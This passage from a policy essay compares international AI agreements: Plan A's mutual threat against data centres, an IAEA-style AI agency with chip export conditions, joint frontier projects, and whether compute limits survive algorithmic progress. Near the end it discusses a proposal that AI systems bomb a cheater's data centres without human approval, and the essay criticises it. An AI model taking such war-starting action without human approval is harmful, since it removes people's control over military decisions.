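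The critic also objects to the loss of privacy, since governments could read nearly everything that people and businesses send to AI models. Worldwide, only 100,000 H100-equivalents could run consumer services that keep no data. Another 100 million could run services that keep data only with some probability, and up to 100 billion could run services with no such protection. The author replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. He also thinks surveillance could be worse without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about what they did with it.

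### The threat to destroy data centres

To discourage cheating, Plan A would put each country's data centres within its rival's reach. The United States would build nearly all of its new ones in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one side broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres.

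The deal would hold back progress in algorithms while the amount of compute grew enormously. Davidson compares the extra chips to dry tinder that someone stacks up while trying to control a fire. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, a 100-fold increase would shorten a year-long explosion to about two weeks, and another 100-fold increase would shorten it to less than a day. That might leave too little time to notice cheating and respond.

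The threat is also less convincing than nuclear deterrence, which succeeds if nobody fires. In Plan A, China would have to carry out its threat after the United States cheated, knowing that it would lose its own data centres too. It might also end up further behind, because each country would keep some chips in protected storage in proportion to its share before the deal. If everything else were destroyed, China's compute would fall from more than half that of the United States to about a tenth.

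To stop the cheating country from rebuilding, the other country would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, which could mean losing most of both countries' physical economies. A third AI power, such as Europe, would complicate this further. If some of Europe's data centres were near the United States and others near China, neither country could shut them all down without the other's help.

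Davidson suggests freezing the number of chips instead and letting algorithms improve slowly. That would leave less compute available for a sudden race, but it would give developers more reason to switch from large models that reason in readable text to efficient models whose reasoning people can't follow. Better algorithms are also easier to steal than chips. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but prefers to start with the freeze because governments could add chips later far more easily than they could persuade anyone to destroy them.

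How much this criticism matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without Plan A. If disaster were almost certain, the added danger from a failed deal would matter little. If the risk were 10%, a deal that collapsed in 2035 could leave the world much worse off than no deal. Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A overall, because he thinks AI progress will have to slow at some point and Plan A is a concrete way to slow it.

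### Chips in exchange for inspections

Belfield's plan starts with national laws. A company planning a training run above 10^26 FLOP would notify its government, and might later need a risk assessment and permission. Regulators would use compute to decide which runs to examine, because they often don't know what a model can do until after training.

An International AI Agency would then help countries adopt similar rules and check that they follow them. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries benefit from nuclear technology. The AI agency would help countries get access to AI and to the skills and computing infrastructure needed to use it, so a country without frontier developers would benefit from joining.

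A separate chip agreement would enforce the agency's standards by letting only countries that met them import large numbers of advanced chips. It is modeled on a rule in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. Only a few exporting countries would need to take part, because the companies that dominate the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country couldn't stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long.

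Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China. Such an agreement could standardise rules among friendly countries, but it would leave out China, whose participation matters most for slowing a race. It would also weaken as China learned to make better chips. Countries that buy chips could resent sellers setting the conditions, much as some countries resent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for allowing only certain countries to have nuclear weapons.

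An agency would take time, too. Governments founded the atomic agency in 1957 but took about 13 more years to agree on a model for inspections. If they founded an AI agency in 2027 and moved at the same speed, they would agree on inspections around 2040. Belfield describes useful steps that governments could take sooner, such as joint safety testing and a registry of chips, but these alone wouldn't restrict what a country does with its compute.

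### Building frontier AI together

Governments could also share control of a joint project. Belfield suggests one led by the United States, with allies and AI companies as partners, and compares it to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter jet. That programme placed countries in tiers, which affected how much technology they received and how early they got the planes. Belfield expects an allied AI project to be safer, more legitimate and better at avoiding rivalry than a project run by a company or a single country, but also the hardest of the three to set up. The expectation about rivalry seems optimistic for a project that excludes China.

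Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a similar project in more detail. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks.) The project would be modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. Members would vote in proportion to their investment, and the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone by simple majority. It would need allies for major decisions, which would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

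Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other member countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to a kill switch for them. That would give a small founding member more power than its votes alone would, although it would probably lose a lot of goodwill if it used the switch.

Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized economies to have a project that neither the United States nor China controls. They argue that a country relying on American or Chinese models could lose access to them or have its data copied, while one that avoided those models could fall behind economically and militarily. A joint project could also draw on researchers with ties to its member countries. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

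The cost would be high but not impossible for a large group. The memo projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the machines for it $20.6 billion. The EU alone has committed more than €20 billion to AI infrastructure. But the members would also have to pay for salaries, research and running the finished models, and keep investing in later ones.

An allied project that absorbed American companies would reduce the number of competitors in the race, while a successful middle-power project would add one. In Gan's model, an extra racing lab makes a catastrophe more likely. The greater concern in the memo is two countries controlling a technology that everyone else needs.

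### Do the agreements assign any work?

None of the main designs has a general rule for which AI system does which job. The MIRI agreement comes fairly close by forbidding some AI research, but the ban would apply to both people and machines. Under the agreement, an existing model could do almost any other work, including monitoring other AI systems or advising an army.

Under Plan A, the AI models released to the public are supposed to be bad at AI research. That would keep one critical process away from the models most people use, and governments would presumably have to decide which other models could do it. They would also decide which new algorithms were too dangerous to use. These rules wouldn't settle whether, for example, a hospital and its insurer should rely on the same model.

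Belfield would let regulators block the release of a model that failed its safety tests, which would rule that model out for a job without deciding which model should do it instead. Forethought's project would hire one or more companies to develop its models, so it would assign the work of building frontier AI but not the work those models would later do. Abecassis and colleagues argue that defence planning and critical infrastructure shouldn't depend on models that a foreign supplier can withdraw. A government that followed this advice would choose systems for those jobs based on where they come from.

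Davidson makes the clearest proposal for assigning work to AI. He worries that leaders would hesitate to destroy a cheater's data centres, and one possible fix he suggests is programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb them without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also let a machine make a decision that could start a war. That would conflict with the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, that people should be involved in major military decisions. After a false alarm, the AI systems could destroy both countries' data centres before anybody had checked it.

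A country could therefore obey any of these agreements while using one model for most of its programming, hiring and security checks. The agreements might slow the arrival of more dangerous systems, but they would do little to reduce the risk that the same mistake appears everywhere at once. Governments would need separate rules for that risk, and could adopt many of them at home without a treaty.

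### Does limiting compute limit capability?

All of these designs assume that compute strongly affects how capable AI becomes. Kaplan's figures from December 2026 suggest that the size of a single training run is a poor guide to capability. Some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier, and Kaplan wrote that most of the recent growth in capability came from better algorithms.

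Suppose one of those models took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure invented for this example.

| Threshold | Source | What would happen to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI agreement | Its developer couldn't train it |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Its developer would have to assess and reduce the risks |
| 10^26 FLOP | Belfield | It would avoid the extra scrutiny |

Belfield expected the threshold to rise over time, so that it applied only to the few largest models, but Kaplan's figures suggest it should have fallen. Belfield did warn that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly.

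Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years to hold models to the same level of ability. The 16 H100s that anyone could own under the MIRI agreement would finish a run of that size in about a week.

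Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of getting answers from a model, which also falls when chips become cheaper, so the estimate can't simply replace the threefold figure for training. It matters more for limits on inference. If greater efficiency explained the whole fall, 100,000 chips could do next year what 1.3 million do now, and Plan A's small allowance for private AI services would cover much more work every year unless governments kept reducing it.

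Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as compute because of these trends. They also worry about sudden jumps. One estimate they cite is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An agreement that could adjust to gradual improvement might not have time to adjust to another jump like that.

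The best defence of compute limits is that finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Going by Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chips, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take less than 1% of the company's yearly computing capacity. Anthropic uses far more than that for research and training, so a limit on its total research compute could slow it down even if a limit on each training run did not.

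Hidden chips illustrate the difference. If inspectors missed 1.5% of the 15 million H100-equivalents in existence in January 2026, those 225,000 could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Copying a known method takes much less compute than discovering a series of better ones. The ten-year estimate is uncertain, partly because nobody knows how well AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments.

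Plan A's public research would weaken this defence, since a secret project could use everyone else's discoveries. Davidson points out that it could also immediately use the algorithms that governments had banned as too dangerous. The MIRI agreement avoids some of this by aiming to prevent the discoveries, but that requires controlling what scientists may study.

Better algorithms would help the middle powers. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer alone could do 10^26 FLOP in about four months, if each of its AI chips counts as one H100. A group of countries might therefore have enough compute for a training run like those behind many 2026 Claude models. They would still lack Anthropic's unpublished methods, and would need a lot more compute to develop their own.

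An agreement can be useful even if it only works for a while. Astral Codex Ten accepts that Plan A would fail once people could train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, and argues that governments should use the time before then to make AI safe. That makes sense if making AI safe takes no more than a decade or two, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can promise it will.

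Someone would have to keep lowering the compute limits as algorithms improved. The council in MIRI's proposal could do this without the consent of every member country, as long as the United States and China agreed. Under Plan A, each reduction could require another negotiation between governments whose companies had already paid for the chips.
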